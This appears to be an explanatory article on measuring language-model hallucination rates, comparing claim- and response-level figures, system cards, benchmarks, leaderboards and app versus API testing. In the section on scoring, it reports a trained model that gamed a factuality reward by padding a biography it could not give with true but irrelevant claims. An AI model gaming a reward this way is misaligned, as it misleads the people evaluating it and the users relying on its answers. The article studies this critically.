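If errors are not independent, the share of claims that are wrong, *p*, only limits the range of possible values for the share of responses that contain an error. If every response has *n* claims, that share is at least *p*, when every claim in the affected responses is wrong, and at most *np*, when each error is in a different response.

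The figures for GPT-5 allow a rough test of the formula. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in the original system card, gives both rates and the average number of correct claims per response. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error, as measured |
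|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured shares are far lower, partly because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response rate doesn't. Clustering probably explains some of the rest. A model that confuses Ilse Varnholt with another engineer will get her birthplace, college and bridge wrong together, and a model that misreads a question can get every claim in its answer wrong. Suppose responses average 7.5 claims, 90% of responses have no errors, and 45% of the claims in the other 10% are wrong. The overall claim error rate is again 4.5%, but only 10% of responses contain an error, not 29%.

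### Two system cards, two rates for GPT-5 Thinking

In the August 2025 system card, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong. In the December card, the rate was 1.1%, according to Lyubimova. Yet the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If the model had improved, both rates should have fallen, so something in the test must have changed.

OpenAI describes both tests in almost the same words, as prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, graded by a model with web access. The December card doesn't explain the difference. In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per response, several for each response with a major error. If its responses still had about 7.5 claims in December, it made only 0.08 wrong claims per response. At least 0.07 of those would be major errors, because 7.3% of responses had one, so there would be almost no minor errors.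 The December grader may have ignored most minor errors, or the responses may have been much longer.

The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), adds a third set of numbers. It gives the share of ChatGPT answers without errors, from which these error rates follow:

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |

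OpenAI advertised the improvement as 30% fewer responses with errors, but that figure holds only with search enabled. The 6.1% also differs from the 5.8% in the system card published the same day.

*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, relays Mashable's report of average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. These are almost certainly percentages of responses, measured without search, because the 12.7% matches GPT-5.1's rate without search in the announcement. Readers could find hallucination rates of 0.8%, 5.8%, 6.1%, 10.9% and 12.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

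### Changing one choice at a time

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 Thinking on public prompts, with and without web access. It used its o3 model to list the relevant claims in each response and check them online in batches of ten. The first three rates below come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Change | Rate |
|---|---|
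| Start: LongFact questions about broad concepts, with web search, by claim | 0.7% |
| Turn off web search | 1.1% |
| Ask for biographies instead | 3.7% |
| Count biographies with any wrong claim, assuming 30 independent claims each | 68% |

The last rate is a calculation, and clustering would lower it. Still, changing the unit has by far the largest effect. The effect of web search also depends on the model. Turning it off raised the rate on biographies from 1.0% to 3.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, but from 5.7% to 24.2% for o3.

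Error rates also depend on what the prompt asks the model to produce. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a *Nature* article in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of citations wrong. Its error rate for claims about people, places and other specific subjects, also without access, was 1.4%. GPT-4o did slightly better on those claims, at 1.1%, but got about twice as many citations wrong as GPT-5, so the two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

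On SimpleQA, the ranking of two models reverses depending on whether errors are divided by all questions or only by the questions each model answered. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined about 5%. Its smaller version, GPT-5 Thinking mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The smaller model therefore has the lower error rate across all questions (26% versus 40%) but the higher error rate across answered questions (about 54% versus 42%).

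| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 42% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

OpenAI uses the formula in the first row, and AA-Omniscience uses the one in the third. OpenAI reports a rate of 40% for GPT-5 Thinking, but AA-Omniscience's formula would give it about 89%. Someone who compared the 40% with another model's 60% on AA-Omniscience could easily conclude that GPT-5 Thinking guesses less. The comparison is made worse by the two tests using different questions.

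### The same responses, scored differently

Published tests usually differ in several ways at once. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They used each of five methods to train the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to be more factual. They then scored the results in the same way, with VeriScore for biographies and general questions, and a judge with stored answers for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

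None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The largest gain in precision on biographies was 2.3 points, for a method called FAITH, and it came from answers that were typically a single word. The researchers then changed the scoring and left the responses as they were. Unless marked, these results are for the untrained model:

| Change in scoring | Measure | Before | After |
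|---|---|---|---|
| Check claims against the person's Wikipedia article, not web search | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Stop crediting irrelevant claims | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Stop crediting irrelevant claims | Precision, general questions | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Raise *K* from 5 to 29 | F1@*K*, biographies | 44.2% | 33.1% |
| Leave out responses with no claims | Precision, general questions (FAITH) | 10.1% | 78.1% |
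| Replace GPT-4o as judge with gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 46.6% |

Wikipedia supported two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. Changing the evidence source also moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking.

The relevance filter matters because a model can score well by making true but irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider soil and climate. The response received a factuality reward of 0.93 because those claims are true. But the filter is unreliable. Among the removed claims on which two human annotators agreed, they judged only 55% to be irrelevant, so the drops in the table are probably too large.

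Each value of *K* was the median number of claims in a group of models that the researchers had scored. One group included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers pulled the median down to 5. Even a small change in *K* could alter a conclusion. After relevance filtering, a method called FactGRPO had a statistically significant advantage in F1@*K* on biographies when *K* was 20, but not when it was 23.

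VeriScore gives a response with no claims a precision of zero. FAITH's answers to general questions averaged 0.1 claims, so nearly all of them scored zero. Excluding the answers with no claims raised its precision by 68 points, but the higher figure describes only the few answers that contained a claim. Neither figure is much use without the number of claims.

A claim extractor run twice on the same responses returned identical lists of claims less than half the time. Using a second judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but the two methods that had done much worse than the untrained model under the first judge still did much worse under the second.

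Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both thought that 24 weren't claims at all. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare, and VeriScore matched their shared verdicts 84% of the time. The researchers upheld 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those shares held for all of the untrained model's biographies, the true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. That estimate is rough because it relies on the claims they agreed on, which were probably easier.

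Amatya and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices moved scores more than any training method did. This holds for the gains but not for all the losses, since FactGRPO lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 18 points and FAITH lowered it by 25. The study also used one small model and shorter training than some of the original papers, so it is weak evidence that the methods never work. It is much better evidence about how scoring affects results, because every comparison in the table uses identical responses.

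### Tests on errors that users flagged

OpenAI has since moved to harder prompts. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, uses three sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI warns that the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary ChatGPT use. It also now counts a response as bad if it contains any factual error, not just a major one.

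The card's text gives error rates only as reductions relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the others. A 60% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%.

Reductions from successive releases can't simply be combined either. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Verge (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. For the next step, DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* gives a 68% reduction on high-stakes prompts for Sol. Combining the two high-stakes figures would suggest that Sol makes 85% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant. But the first figure is based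 on claims and the second on responses, and the prompts may have changed in between.

The flagged conversations also favour new models somewhat, as any set chosen for older models' failures does.

### What leaderboards have in common

Public leaderboards avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same prompts and judge. For its leaderboard, Vectara has models summarise supplied documents and uses its own checker to measure what share of the summaries are unfaithful. In late 2025, it replaced its mostly short documents with a larger, harder set that includes much longer ones, so only results from the same version of the leaderboard are comparable. GPT-5.5's rate of 9.3% on the new set is higher than the best models' rates on the old one, which were below 2%, but the difference doesn't show that newer models summarise less faithfully.

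Leaderboards for different tasks can rank the same models differently. In CodingFleet's 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 Mini had a hallucination rate of 5.5% on Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 12.0%. But Opus 4.7 came second among current models on the AA-Omniscience index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vectara's leaderboard tests whether a model adds facts that aren't in the text it is summarising, while AA-Omniscience tests whether a model avoids answering from memory when its memory is unreliable.

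Model rankings seem to change less when only the judge differs than when the task does. FaithBench's human labels and Vectara's checker ranked models almost identically, whereas the rankings from POPE and a test of free image descriptions barely matched. Both comparisons were small, but they suggest choosing a leaderboard by its task before looking at its scores.

For the same reason, conclusions drawn from one leaderboard may not hold on other tests. CodingFleet concludes that reasoning doubles or triples hallucinations across all model families. But in OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 9.6% for the version without reasoning. Reasoning could help a model check facts online and still lead it to add unsupported inferences to a summary.

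### Chatbot apps and developer interfaces

Many evaluators send prompts through a developer interface, or API, instead of testing the chatbot that the public uses. The API is cheaper to automate but may lack the app's search tool, hidden instructions and safeguards. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that ChatGPT can browse by default, while many API queries don't use browsing. It also says that its research setup for GPT-5.2 may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT.

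This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 or 8%.

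Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. If so, the interface doesn't explain Claude's high rate. An evaluator could settle such a dispute by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and publishing the two rates separately.

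The right version to test depends on who will use the result. A voter needs the rate for the app, with whatever search and safeguards it has that week, while a company building its own voting assistant needs the rate for the API, because its product won't automatically have the app's protections. A rate from one is weak evidence about the other unless someone has tested both.

### What to publish with a rate

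For a hallucination rate to be comparable with another, the report should state:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the date, and whether the test used an app or an API;
- the tools available to the model, especially web search;
- where the prompts came from, what share of the candidates the evaluator kept, and whether any model's failures guided the choice;
- whether the rate counts claims, sentences or responses, how the evaluator extracted any claims, and how many there were per response;
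- whether minor errors, irrelevant claims and claims without evidence count as errors;
- the denominator, with separate counts of correct, wrong and declined answers and of responses with no claims;
- the evidence source and when the evaluator collected the evidence;
- the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates on good and bad claims separately;
- the number of prompts, and a confidence interval that allows for clustering.

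A single accuracy figure for the grader isn't enough to judge a reported hallucination rate. In the GPT-5 system card, people agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the results, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But when the grader marks only 0.8% of claims wrong, how often it flags correct claims matters most, and that can't be worked out from the 75% agreement figure.

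Evaluators can't always publish everything on the list, particularly when the prompts come from private conversations. But they can publish counts, which reveal nothing private and let readers do some of the conversions themselves. For example, readers can calculate all three of the SimpleQA rates above from the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers, but they can't calculate the other two from one rate alone.
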